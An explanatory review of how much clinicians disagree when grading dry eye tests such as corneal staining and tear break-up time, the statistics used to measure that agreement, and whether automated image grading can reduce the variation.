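# How far clinicians disagree when reading eye tests, and whether automated image grading reduces the variation

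## The eye tests, the grading scales and the claim about automation

Many tests of the front of the eye depend on a clinician's judgement. An ophthalmologist or optometrist looks through a microscope at the cornea, the clear window in front of the pupil, or at the conjunctiva, the thin membrane over the white of the eye, and records a grade, a count or a time in seconds. Two clinicians can give the same eye different results, and so can one clinician on two occasions. Software now does some of this grading from photographs and videos, and many researchers expect it to make the results more consistent.

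Most of the evidence comes from dry eye disease. A film of tears normally covers the eye, with a thin layer of oil on top that slows evaporation. The meibomian glands, which lie in rows inside the eyelids, produce the oil. In dry eye disease, the film breaks apart too soon or becomes too concentrated, and the surface beneath it may become inflamed and damaged. *TFOS DEWS III* (Wolffsohn, Benítez-del-Castillo and colleagues, 2025), the latest diagnostic report of the Tear Film & Ocular Surface Society's Dry Eye Workshop, defines the disease as always causing symptoms, so surface damage alone does not qualify. Estimates of its prevalence range from 5 to 50%, which *Artificial Intelligence in Dry Eye Disease* (Storås, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) attributes to differences in diagnostic criteria and study populations.

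### What a clinician does and sees

The basic instrument is the slit lamp, a microscope with an adjustable beam of light. The patient rests their chin and forehead against a frame while the clinician moves the beam across the eye. Wolffsohn and colleagues advise checking the lashes for crusting, the lid margins for blocked gland openings, the conjunctiva for redness and swelling, the cornea for ulcers and wounds, and the fluid behind the cornea for inflammatory cells. Many of these checks help rule out infections, allergies and badly fitting contact lenses, which can all resemble dry eye.

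Clinicians look for damage on the cornea by applying fluorescein, a dye that glows green under blue light. It marks places where the surface cells have lost their seal with one another, which appear as bright dots, either separate or merged into patches. Equipment and timing affect what they see. Wolffsohn and colleagues recommend looking one to four minutes after applying the dye, using blue light of about 495 nanometres, which excites the dye best, and a filter that blocks the reflected blue. The traditional "cobalt blue" filter on a slit lamp peaks near 450 nanometres. Two clinicians with different lamps could therefore see different numbers of dots before they start grading.

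A second dye, lissamine green, shows damage on the conjunctiva as coloured dots, which the clinician looks for under white light. It also stains the lid wiper, the strip of lid margin that sweeps across the eye at each blink. The clinician estimates how long the stained band is and how much of the margin's width it covers.

Tear break-up time is also measured with fluorescein. The patient blinks and then holds the eye open while the clinician times from the last blink to the first dark gap in the glowing film. In *Lid wiper epitheliopathy* (2025), for example, examiners used a stopwatch and took the mean of three readings. The clinician has to decide what counts as a gap and react to it, often within a few seconds. The dye also adds fluid to the tear film and makes it less stable, so the film generally breaks sooner than it would without the dye.

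Non-invasive break-up time is measured without the dye. The instrument projects a pattern, usually a set of concentric rings called a Placido disc, onto the eye and records the reflection, which distorts where the tear film breaks. In many instruments, software reports the time of the first distortion, but people still choose the settings. Wolffsohn and colleagues point out that, because there is no gold standard, developers can adjust how large a distortion must be before the software counts it, and so bring a new instrument's results closer to those of existing ones. Many of these devices give similar times, but some do not.

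Redness comes from widened blood vessels in the conjunctiva, and clinicians commonly grade it against reference photographs. *The Comparison between the Composition of 100% Autologous Serum and 100% Platelet-Rich Plasma Eye Drops* used a five-step scale: none (0), very slight (1), slight (2), moderate (3) and severe (4). When the redness falls between two photographs, the observer has to choose between them.

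In meibography, the clinician turns the eyelid outward and photographs its inner surface in near-infrared light to show the meibomian glands, which are otherwise hidden. The glands appear as stripes, and the grade reflects how much gland tissue is missing. In *Comparing Tear Film Viscosity between Sjögren and Non-Sjögren Dry Eye Disease*, one doctor graded the loss from 0 to 4, with each step representing another 25% of the gland area, and kept the worse grade of the two lids.

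The order of the tests can also affect the results, because bright light and a long pause between blinks can make the eye water, and dye changes the tear film for later tests. Wolffsohn and colleagues therefore start with the questionnaire, measure non-invasive break-up time early, and leave staining and meibography until late in the visit.

### Three scales for staining

Clinicians have several ways of turning a stained cornea into a number, and the task differs from one to the next.

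In the Oxford scheme, the clinician compares the staining with a chart of drawings, lettered A to E, and gives the cornea as a whole a grade from 0 to 5, judging the overall density by eye without counting dots. The chart also has grades for the conjunctiva. *Evaluation of Dry Eye Disease Signs, Symptoms, and Vision-Related Quality of Life* (2025) states that the number of dots increases tenfold (one logarithmic unit) between the first two drawings and about threefold (half a unit) at each later step. A disagreement of one grade near the top of the chart can therefore represent a threefold difference in the amount of staining.

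The US National Eye Institute (NEI) scale divides the cornea into five zones (central, upper, lower, nasal and temporal). The clinician grades each zone from 0 to 3 and adds the grades to give a total out of 15. Examiners in *High-Intensity Use of Smartphone Can Significantly Increase the Diagnostic Rate* gave a zone 1 for fewer than 30 dots, 2 for more than 30 separate dots, and 3 where dots had fused or where filaments (fine strands of mucus and dead cells) clung to the surface. The total depends heavily on where the damage lies. By those definitions, five dots score 5 if each is in a different zone, while 25 dots in a single zone score 1. Two clinicians who see the same dot near a border can also reach different totals if they assign it to different zones.

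The Sjögren's ocular staining score is based on counting dots of dye on the surface of the eye. Researchers devised it for Sjögren's disease, in which the immune system attacks the glands that make tears and saliva. *Predictive value of dry eye disease signs* (2025) gives the scoring for the cornea: no dots score 0, one to five score 1, six to 30 score 2, and more than 30 score 3. The examiner adds a point for dots in the central 4 millimetres, another for any filament and another for any merged patch, for a maximum of 6. The conjunctiva adds up to 3 points each for the nasal and temporal sides, with steps at 10, 33 and more than 100 dots of lissamine green, so the total runs from 0 to 12. In *Comparative Utility of Tear Film and Ocular Surface Parameters* (2026), two investigators independently graded the staining on this scale without knowing which participants had Sjögren's disease.

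Wolffsohn and colleagues expect counting the stained dots to give more consistent results than grading when the purpose is diagnosis. That is plausible for a lightly stained cornea, but when there are dozens of dots, some faint and some touching, the count is also an estimate.

### The 2025 rule for diagnosing dry eye

Diagnosis in *TFOS DEWS III* starts with the OSDI-6, a six-item questionnaire whose scores the clinician adds up. A patient with a total of at least 4 has dry eye disease if at least one sign is also positive and no other condition explains the findings. The three signs are an unstable tear film, a high concentration of dissolved particles in the tears (high osmolarity) and staining of the eye's surface.

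| Sign | Positive result | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive break-up time | Under 10 seconds | Usually an instrument's software |
| Break-up time with fluorescein, where no such instrument is available | Under 5 seconds | A clinician watching and timing |
| Tear osmolarity | At least 308 mOsm/L in either eye, or a difference of more than 8 mOsm/L between the eyes | A device that analyses a tear sample |
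| Corneal staining with fluorescein | More than 5 spots | A clinician counting |
| Conjunctival staining with lissamine green | More than 9 spots | A clinician counting |
| Lid-margin staining with lissamine green | At least 2 mm long and at least 25% of the margin's width | A clinician estimating |

This table leaves out redness and meibography because clinicians use them after the diagnosis, to work out what is driving the disease in a given patient. Better agreement on either would make treatment decisions more uniform without changing who receives the diagnosis. An Oxford grade or an NEI total cannot be used directly in the rule, because the spot limits follow the Sjögren's score. On that score, the corneal grade rises from 1 to 2 at more than five spots, and the conjunctival grade rises from 0 to 1 at more than nine.

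Half of the rows depend on a person's reading of a stain, and so does a fourth row in clinics that have no instrument for measuring non-invasive break-up time. Wolffsohn and colleagues describe staining and fluorescein break-up time as "purportedly objective" signs that people often score subjectively. Staining also finds the most patients. In a large study that they cite, symptoms plus a full staining examination identified 87.7% of the people who met the complete rule, while leaving out either osmolarity or non-invasive break-up time missed fewer than 5%. The share fell to 44.6% when only corneal staining was counted alongside symptoms. Even an accurate program therefore covers a limited part of the examination if it reads only photographs of the cornea.

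Near a cut-off, a small difference in reading can change the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has symptoms, normal osmolarity, a stable tear film and a few green dots on the cornea. One clinician counts five dots and another counts seven in the same eye. Only the second would diagnose dry eye disease. This difference between people judging the same eye or image is called inter-observer variation. If the first clinician counts five dots in a photograph and seven in the same photograph a week later, the difference is intra-observer variation, which arises within one person. The two can occur together or separately. For example, a clinician may be consistent from week to week and still count more dots than every colleague. Examining the patient again, rather than the photograph, adds another source of difference because the eye may have changed in the meantime.

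Some disagreement comes from the diagnostic criteria rather than the readers. The Asian Dry Eye Society sets its limit for fluorescein break-up time at under 5 seconds and accepts any of four questionnaires, while the Korean Dry Eye Society sets its limit at under 7 seconds. A patient whose tear film breaks up at 6 seconds has an unstable film under the Korean criteria and a stable one under the Asian criteria, even if every clinician times it perfectly. Only a common rule can remove this inconsistency, and *TFOS DEWS III* is meant to produce agreement on one.

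### The claim about automation

Storås and colleagues argue for AI in what they describe as the first literature review of its use in dry eye disease. They write in the abstract that many of the tests rely on an experienced observer to interpret images, which may be subjective and lead to variation in diagnosis, and that AI could therefore make diagnosis more objective. They are less cautious in the introduction, where they write that AI tools can interpret images "automatically and objectively, saving time and providing consistency in diagnosis".

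Later reviews have repeated the argument, sometimes with less caution. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Corneal Diseases* (2025) states that AI "potentially" improves the accuracy and consistency of diagnosis. *Dry Eye Disease*, a 2026 review, omits the qualifier and states that AI already reduces inter-observer variability in clinical practice.

The argument joins two claims that need different evidence. The first is that clinicians' readings vary enough to matter. Researchers can test this without any software by having several clinicians grade the same eyes. Storås and colleagues largely assume it. They cite only one work for the subjectivity of the readings, a 2007 conference paper that used eight videos and described software for detecting dry areas in the tear film.

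The other claim is that software would make diagnosis more consistent, and the 45 studies that Storås and colleagues reviewed provide only indirect evidence on this. Most of the studies that analysed images scored a program by how closely it matched a reference standard (the answer treated as correct), which was commonly a clinician's opinion, and in many cases only one clinician's. A program trained on one optometrist's labels can reproduce that optometrist's habits as well as the skill. For one program that timed fluorescein break-up, more than 90% of videos came within 2.5 seconds of the experts' values, and Storås and colleagues judged the automatic timings in this group of studies acceptable. However, an error of 2.5 seconds could put many patients on the wrong side of a 5-second cut-off. The review stresses that few teams had tested their programs on independent data, and it calls for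 a shared test set and for prospective trials in patients.

Wolffsohn and colleagues are more cautious about AI. They see a clear use for it in outlining structures such as the meibomian glands, but find rating corneal staining "more challenging". They also doubt that software should be called intelligent if it only detects a change in contrast or the edge of a ring. Their more fundamental objection is that automated diagnosis requires an agreed group of patients who definitely have the disease, and dry eye has no gold standard for selecting them.

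Even if clinicians' readings vary widely, software helps only if several other conditions are met. The variation has to come from the reader, because a grading program cannot correct for a change in the tear film or a badly timed drop of dye. The program also has to give the same grade to a second photograph of an unchanged eye, including with other cameras and other patients. Grading a single photograph the same way every time is not enough, since any program with fixed settings will do that. The grade must also be right, or every clinic will make the same mistake. Where a clinician makes the final decision, the program's advice has to bring different clinicians closer to the same diagnosis.

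## How disagreement is measured and how much of it a better reader could remove

To find out whether software would make eye tests more consistent, researchers have to measure how far clinicians' results differ and how much of that difference arises when someone reads the eye or the image. They report disagreement with several statistics, and the same set of grades can look good on one and poor on another. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) report that the studies of fetal heart-rate traces they reviewed used "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably and seldom justified their choice of statistic. The guide defines agreement as how close two results for the same patient are, and reliability as how well a test tells patients apart despite its errors.

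### Kappa and weighted kappa

Suppose two graders look at 100 photographs of the cornea, record whether each one shows staining, and agree on 80. Some of those matches would have occurred even if both had guessed. Kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each report staining in half of 100 photographs, 50 matches would be expected by chance. If they actually match on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, meaning that they achieved 30 of the 50 possible matches beyond those expected by chance.

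Chance agreement depends on how common the finding is, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* identifies this as the major concern about kappa. If each grader now finds staining in only 10 of the 100 photographs and they agree on 90, chance predicts 82 matches because both call most corneas clear. Kappa falls to 0.44, although the graders agree more often than before.

Plain kappa has another weakness when there are several ordered grades. It treats a 2 against a 3 as just as bad as a 0 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

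weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weighted kappa measures disagreement as the average number of grades between the two results. Quadratic weighted kappa averages the square of that number, so large mismatches count for much more. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two experts sorted 33 heart-rate traces into normal, suspicious and pathological. They chose the same category for 23 traces and were one category apart on the other 10. The average gap was 0.30 categories, against 0.88 expected by chance, so the linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.88 = 0.66. The same ratings give a plain kappa of 0.55 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.77.

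Weighting usually raises kappa, but it can also lower it. Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recalculated how well radiologists had judged the response of liver tumours to treatment in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*. For one radiologist, plain kappa against the reference standard was 0.22 and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.18. Five of that radiologist's 14 mismatches were between opposite ends of the three-step scale.

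### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares variances. The variance of a set of values is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

ICC = variance between eyes / (variance between eyes + error variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) calculates the ICC from invented measurements of how far six people's lower spines bend. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors have a variance of 12.8. The ICC is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43, so less than half of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences between people.

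The ICC depends on the patients as well as the graders. Suppose a group of graders has an error variance of 2. If they grade a sample that ranges from clear to badly damaged corneas, with a variance of 18 between eyes, their ICC is 0.90. If they work in a clinic where nearly everyone has mild staining, and the variance between eyes is only 2, their ICC is 0.50, even though their error variance is the same.

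Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, and a study that does not name its form is hard to interpret. An ICC can describe a single grader or the average of several. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, show that the averaged form divides the error variance by the number of graders, because individual errors partly cancel out. They advise using the single-grader form when one person will do the grading in practice, which is normal in an eye clinic.

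The forms also differ in how they treat a constant gap between graders. Suppose one grader always gives 2 points more than another, and the variance between eyes is 6. A "consistency" ICC ignores the gap and is 1, while an "absolute agreement" ICC counts it as error and is 0.75. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend absolute agreement when a score will be compared with a fixed criterion. A diagnostic limit of more than five spots is one such criterion.

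### Limits of agreement, and why a high correlation can mislead

Kappa and the ICC have no units. Limits of agreement stay in the units of the test, such as seconds or spots:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, demonstrated limits of agreement on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. They rounded 1.96 up to 2 and took two standard deviations either side of the mean, which gave limits of −79.7 and 75.5. The meters could therefore differ by nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use, even though the correlation between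 the meters was 0.94.

Correlation is high whenever the points on a graph lie close to any upward-sloping straight line. Suppose one clinician counts 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12 dots on five corneas and another counts exactly twice as many on each. Their correlation is a perfect 1. But if staining is defined as more than five dots, the first clinician finds it in two of the eyes and the second finds it in four.

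Correlation is also higher when the patients vary more. In the breathing data it was 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above, but 0.94 for everyone together. Bland and Altman say it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than across the two combined. For the same reason, a study that mixes clear corneas with severely damaged ones will almost certainly find a high correlation between any two sensible ways of grading them.

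Limits of agreement can also mislead if the differences grow with severity. In *Reliability of 4 clinical grading systems for corneal staining* (2014), the variance between grades rose with the score on the NEI scale, so a single pair of limits would be too wide for mild staining and too narrow for severe staining. Bland and Altman suggest analysing the logarithms of the measurements when the differences are proportional to the size of the measurement.

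### How one study can look both excellent and moderate

Kourukmas, Roth and Geerling (2022), in *Automated vs. human evaluation of corneal staining*, asked 22 graders in Düsseldorf to grade the same photographs on the Oxford scheme. They report an ICC of 0.994, usually labelled "excellent", and an inter-observer kappa of 0.462, usually labelled "moderate".

Averaging may explain part of the gap. The paper does not say which form of the ICC it used. If the figure describes the average of all 22 graders, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the value for one of them, where k is the number of graders:

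single-grader ICC = averaged ICC / (k − (k − 1) × averaged ICC)

With 22 graders, this is 0.994 / (22 − 21 × 0.994), or about 0.88. The difference can be much larger with more graders. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people had an ICC of 0.51 for a single rater and 1.00 (rounded) for the group's average.

The rest of the gap arises because plain kappa counts even a one-grade difference as complete disagreement. If two graders each spread 120 photographs evenly over the six Oxford grades, match on 66, differ by one grade on 48 and differ by two on six, they agree exactly 55% of the time. Since 17% agreement is expected by chance, plain kappa is 0.46. Quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared difference between grades, which averages 0.60 here against 5.83 expected by chance, so it is 0.90. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that quadratic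 weighted kappa estimates a single-grader ICC when there are more than about 20 patients. The same grades can therefore give a plain kappa of 0.46 and a single-grader ICC of about 0.9.

A single-grader ICC of 0.994 would be much harder to reconcile with that kappa, because even if all 54 mismatches in the example were off by only one grade, the quadratic weighted kappa would reach only 0.92. The reported ICC is therefore more likely to be the averaged form, though this is an inference.

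Kourukmas and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the mismatches and conclude that neither statistic is enough alone. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against verbal labels. They recommend reporting a chance-corrected figure alongside a plain one, such as the percentage of exact matches or the average number of grades between two results. They also recommend confidence intervals, because small studies leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, with three experts and 33 heart-rate traces, average agreement between pairs of experts was 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 82%.

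### Where the variation comes from

Two test results can differ for several reasons:

- The patients really differ.
- The same patient's eye has changed from one day to the next.
- The procedure differed, for instance in the amount of dye, the wait before looking or the light.
- The photograph differed in focus, exposure or angle.
- The people reading the eye or the image judged it differently.

Software that grades a photograph can affect only the last of these. Better reading would not help, for example, if two clinics looked at the dye at different times after applying it. Kourukmas and colleagues kept the wait constant by taking every photograph 30 seconds after applying fluorescein. In clinics the wait can vary. For lissamine green, a World Council of Optometry (2026) summary backed by the eye-care company Alcon allows one to five minutes. Adding dye also shortens break-up time, which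 is why Wolffsohn and colleagues set a lower limit for fluorescein.

An invented case shows how much a better reader could achieve. Suppose the variance of a staining score is made up of 6 from real differences between patients, 1.5 from the day, the procedure and the photograph together, and 1.5 from reading. If each patient comes back on another day and a different clinician reads the result, the ICC is

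6 / (6 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.67

Perfectly consistent reading removes the last 1.5 of variance and raises the ICC to 6 / 7.5 = 0.80. The ICC cannot reach 1 because the eye, the procedure and the photograph still vary. The limits of agreement between two visits would narrow from about ±4.8 points to about ±3.4.

Clinics could get part of this gain without software by averaging the readings of several clinicians. With two clinicians per visit, the ICC would be 0.73, and with ten it would be 0.78, still below the ceiling of 0.80.

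The gain can differ even when the starting ICC is the same. Suppose instead that the day, procedure and photograph contribute 0.5 and reading contributes 2.5. The ICC is again 0.67, but perfect reading would now raise it to 0.92. To predict how much software would help, researchers need to know how much of the error comes from reading, which a single figure from repeat visits cannot show.

Studies in which everyone grades the same photographs isolate the disagreement that comes from reading. In Düsseldorf, for instance, all the graders saw the same images, so the dye, timing and light could not have caused their disagreement. But these studies make the whole test look more reliable than it is. If a cornea had more staining than usual on the day of the photograph, every grader sees the extra staining, and the calculation counts it as a real difference between patients. In the original invented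 case, the ICC from photographs would be 7.5 / 9 = 0.83 instead of 0.67, and perfect reading would appear to remove all the error.

### Coarse and fine scales

A scale with only a few steps adds rounding error. When redness is graded in whole numbers, 2.4 and 1.6 are both recorded as 2, so a real improvement from 2.4 to 1.6 after treatment can go unnoticed. A trivial change from 2.4 to 2.6 raises the recorded grade from 2 to 3.

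Two clinicians are more likely to choose the same grade when a scale has fewer grades, but coarse scales are worse at detecting change. Bailey, Bullimore and colleagues (1991) examined this effect in *Clinical grading and the effects of scaling*, using a hypothetical data set and a mathematical model. They conclude that a step should be no larger than one standard deviation of the differences between measurements. Above that size, the confidence limits widen sharply.

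Finer grading steps help less and less as reading error begins to dominate, and most of the benefit comes from moving from whole grades to half grades. Rounding to steps of width w adds roughly w²/12 to the variance. If a clinician's redness readings have a standard deviation of 0.55 grades, their variance is 0.30. Whole-grade steps add 0.083 to that, or more than a quarter. Half-grade steps add 0.021, or about 7%, and steps of a tenth of a grade add less than 0.001.

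In *Optimising Subjective Anterior Eye Grading Precision*, Vianya-Estopa, Nagra and colleagues (2020) compared grading in whole steps, half steps and tenths. They had 127 optometry students and 61 qualified practitioners grade redness in live images of four people's eyes, using all three step sizes for every eye. The differences between pairs of graders had a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.87 grades, so by Bailey's rule whole steps were too large and half steps were small enough. Among students grading the white of the eye, the average distance from the group's mean was 0.51 grades with whole steps, 0.42 with half steps and 0.40 with tenths. Vianya-Estopa and colleagues recommend half steps, but all four people had healthy eyes, so the result may not hold for severe redness.

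*The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, supports the same conclusion with a computer simulation in which reliability rose steadily up to seven scale points and hardly at all beyond that, even with 100 points. People also tend not to use every value on a very fine scale. Kourukmas and colleagues note that graders scoring staining from 0 to 100 favour multiples of five. Software can report a count or an area without rounding, but the extra digits are useful only if the measurement is that accurate.

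Graders match exactly less often when a scale has finer steps, even if the measurement improves. So a lower kappa on a 16-point scale than on a six-point scale does not show that the 16-point scale is worse.

### Why diagnoses differ most near a cut-off

Two clinicians are more likely to reach opposite results when an eye is close to the diagnostic limit. One such limit is more than five spots on the cornea. Suppose a clinician's counts are normally distributed around the true number with a standard deviation of 2, and the clinician rounds to the nearest whole number. An eye with six spots should be positive, but the clinician will record five or fewer about 40% of the time. Two clinicians working independently will therefore disagree about that eye about 48% of the time (2 × 0.40 × 0.60).

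| True number of spots | Correct result | One clinician is wrong | Two clinicians disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Negative | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | Negative | 40% | 48% |
| 6 | Positive | 40% | 48% |
| 8 | Positive | 11% | 19% |
| 10 | Positive | 1% | 2% |
| 12 | Positive | 0.06% | 0.1% |

At 12 spots, the same clinicians with the same errors almost never disagree. How often a clinic's staff disagree on a diagnosis therefore depends heavily on how many of their patients are close to the limit. Equally skilled staff could report near-perfect agreement at a specialist clinic full of severe cases but not at a clinic that screens people with mild symptoms.

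Halving the reading error to a standard deviation of 1 helps much more with some eyes than with others. For an eye with eight spots, the chance that one clinician is wrong falls from 11% to under 1%. For an eye with six spots, it falls only from 40% to 31%, and two clinicians still disagree 43% of the time. More precise reading therefore leaves fewer patients with doubtful results, but it does little for those right at the limit until it is nearly exact.

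Disagreement affects the final diagnosis less than the table suggests, because a patient with symptoms needs only one positive sign for a diagnosis. Two clinicians who disagree about the spots on the cornea will still reach the same diagnosis if both find, for example, high osmolarity.

### Consistent readings can be wrong

A clinician who always counts three spots too few would give the same eye the same count every time, so the ICC for repeat readings would be 1 and the limits of agreement would have no width. But the clinician would record an eye with eight spots as having five, and would miss every patient with six, seven or eight spots. If every clinic counted this way, or used a program that did, inter-observer variation would disappear but the same patients would still go undiagnosed.

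Comparing graders with each other can reveal an error only if some of them do not share it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC indicates a systematic difference between raters. If every rater counts three too few, there is no such difference. Detecting a shared error requires comparison with a known quantity. Bland and Altman call this calibration and distinguish it from comparing two imperfect methods. Corneal staining has no accepted true value. Kourukmas and colleagues instead used the grade that graders chose most often, but most graders can make the same error.

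Imperfect graders also make it hard to recognise a good program. Bland and Altman warn that even a perfect new method will not agree with an old one whose results vary. In the invented case with a reading variance of 1.5, a program that recovered exactly what each photograph showed would have a correlation of only about 0.91 with a single clinician's readings (the square root of 7.5 / 9). If part of that reading variance came from the clinician's habits, a less correct program that copied those habits could score higher than the perfect one.

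## Panels of clinicians grading the same photographs

When several people grade the same photographs, they can disagree only in how they read them. In *Reliability of 4 clinical grading systems for corneal staining*, 11 ophthalmologists graded 122 photographs of corneas damaged by various surface diseases. They used the Oxford scheme, the NEI scale, the Sjögren's ocular staining score and an index combining the area and density of staining, then graded everything again a week later. The inter-observer ICCs ranged from 0.981 to 0.991 and the intra-observer ICCs from 0.939 to 0.998, with the NEI scale performing best. The investigators rated all four scales "excellent" and concluded that they may be useful regardless of who grades.

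### How far apart "excellent" graders can be

The inter-observer ICCs almost certainly describe the reliability of the average grade from all 11 ophthalmologists, not of a single ophthalmologist's grade. The investigators compared the variance with the severity of the staining, and on the Oxford scheme it was about 0.3 whether the staining was mild or severe. If that is the variance among the 11 grades for a photograph, a single-grader ICC of 0.981 would require a variance of about 15 between photographs. The maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 5 is 6.25, with half the photographs at 0 and half at 5. Averaging 11 grades cuts the error variance to about 0.03, so an ICC of 0.981 would require a variance of only 1.4 between photographs, which is an ordinary spread.

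By the Spearman-Brown formula, the ICC for a single ophthalmologist would be between 0.82 and 0.91. Averaging would also explain why the lowest intra-observer ICC was below the lowest inter-observer ICC, which seems to suggest that people agreed better with their colleagues than with themselves. An intra-observer ICC can average only two gradings, so less of the error cancels out.

With a variance of 0.3, two ophthalmologists grading the same photograph on the Oxford scheme would be within about 1.5 grades of each other 95% of the time. On the 15-point NEI scale, the variance rose from about 1.6 at a total of 3 to about 3.5 at a total of 12, so the same 95% range widens from about 3.5 points to 5.2. A patient whose total falls from 12 to 8 after a change of doctor may therefore not have improved, even though this scale had the best ICC. Severity accounted for only 14% of the differences in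 variance between photographs on the NEI scale, so some mildly stained corneas must also have divided the panel.

*Validation of grading scales for contact lens complications*, an older comparison of four sets of reference pictures, found 95% limits of about ±1.2 grades on average, ranging from ±0.7 for the most consistent observer to ±2.5 for the least. Observers graded staining less reliably than redness. Results also differ between panels. The Düsseldorf graders had an ICC of 0.994, but another panel that Kourukmas and colleagues cite, in which four clinicians graded 61 photographs, had an ICC of only 0.65 on the NEI scale.

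### Half steps, dot counts and zones

A better grading scale might reduce the disagreement without software. In *Optimising subjective grading of corneal staining in Sjögren's syndrome dry eye disease*, Wolffsohn, Recchioni and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experienced ophthalmologists and optometrists to grade 20 photographs of staining in people with Sjögren's disease. The graders first practised on sample images and discussed how their grades differed from those of five experienced colleagues. They then graded the photographs using the Oxford scheme in whole and half steps, an expanded NEI scale and the corneal part of the Sjögren's score, and graded them again 7 to 10 days later.

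Grading in half steps instead of whole steps barely changed the average Oxford grade (2.81 against 2.77), but it brought the two sessions slightly closer together. The second session averaged 0.08 grades lower than the first with whole steps (95% interval 0.19), while the shift with half steps was 0.01 (95% interval 0.17). These intervals are so narrow that they probably describe the panel's average grade. The paper also reports repeatability figures that seem to describe individual graders: 13.4% of the scale with whole steps and 11.9% with half steps, or about 0.67 and 0.60 of a grade.

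Both comparisons show an improvement of about a tenth. Reducing rounding error would alone produce a similar gain. For a grader whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.55 before rounding, switching from whole to half steps reduces the total standard deviation by about 8%. Wolffsohn and colleagues accept that the gain may not be clinically significant but still favour half steps.

Graders varied more when they graded the cornea in five separate zones than when they graded it as a whole. The average grade was 1.86 per zone, compared with 2.77 for the whole cornea. Each zone requires another decision and another rounding, and few scales define the central zone exactly. One scale sets its diameter at half that of the cornea, while another group of researchers used one third.

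If the errors in the five zones were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the interval for the total would be about 0.42 (0.19 × √5). The reported interval was 1.06, slightly more than five times the interval for a single grade. That would happen if a person who grades one zone high on a given day tends to grade all five high.

However, the disadvantage of zones may be smaller than the paper suggests. The paper gives the interval as 5.3% of the scale for zones and 3.9% for the whole cornea, but five zones graded from 0 to 5 have a maximum total of 25, and the zone interval of 1.06 is 4.2% of that. The NEI scale also divides the cornea into zones, and it was the most repeatable of the three scales, at 9.4% of its range.

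Sall, Foulks and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Modified National Eye Institute Grading Scale*, tested a scale that grades each zone from 0 to 4 in half points, giving nine possible grades instead of the original four. They compared it with two versions of the original, one in which the examiner judges staining density and one in which the examiner counts dots. Three examiners graded 18 drawings and 14 photographs on all three scales, then graded them again two to three weeks later. The table shows the average kappa between pairs of examiners at the first reading.

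| Scale | Drawings, plain kappa | Drawings, weighted kappa | Photographs, plain kappa | Photographs, weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NEI, by density | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Original NEI, by dot count | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Modified NEI, half steps | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

On the photographs, plain kappa was lowest for the modified scale, as expected for a scale with more grades. Weighted kappa was almost the same on all three scales, so the extra mismatches were mostly small. The examiners had the most trouble judging density in the drawings. In the lower zone, plain kappa for one pair of examiners was 0.03, barely better than chance. Sall and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the original scale's focus on the densest patch in a zone, because examiners can differ over how far that patch extends. Their modified scale covers all the staining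 in the zone.

The test was small. Each zone's kappa was based on 14 photographs or 18 drawings, and the upper eyelid hid the upper zone in 11 of the photographs, so the photographic results cover only four zones. Lexitas Pharma Services, which developed the modified scale, funded the study and took part in everything except the grading. The examiners were also unusually expert, so ordinary clinicians might agree less well. Two of the examiners, Carolyn Begley and J. Daniel Nelson, had co-written *Review and analysis of grading scales for ocular surface staining* (2019), which found that no staining scale was universally accepted as the gold standard.

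### Enhancing the image

Software can also alter the image and leave the grading to people. Mizukami, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of Image Enhancement on Diagnostic Reliability*, tried this with videos from a smartphone with an attachment that turns it into a portable slit lamp. They filmed 92 eyes of 46 patients with dry eye disease, using the same volume of fluorescein and the same three-minute wait each time. They then made two copies of each video, one with mild and one with strong enhancement of green, the colour of the dye. Two dry eye specialists and a general ophthalmologist read all three versions.

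| Reading | ICC, original video | ICC, mild enhancement | ICC, strong enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear break-up time | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Corneal staining (0 to 9) | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Height of the tear strip along the lower lid (low, middle or high) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Loose folds of conjunctiva (present or absent) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Enhancement improved agreement on break-up time, and mild enhancement improved agreement on staining, but agreement on the other two readings got worse. A dark gap in the tear film stands out better against a brighter green, but strong enhancement may brighten the area around a stained dot until the dot is hard to see. Colour values in an ordinary video run from 0 to 255, so multiplying the green by seven would push every value above 36 to the maximum. The researchers checked each video for overexposed areas, but agreement on staining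 still fell sharply at the strongest setting.

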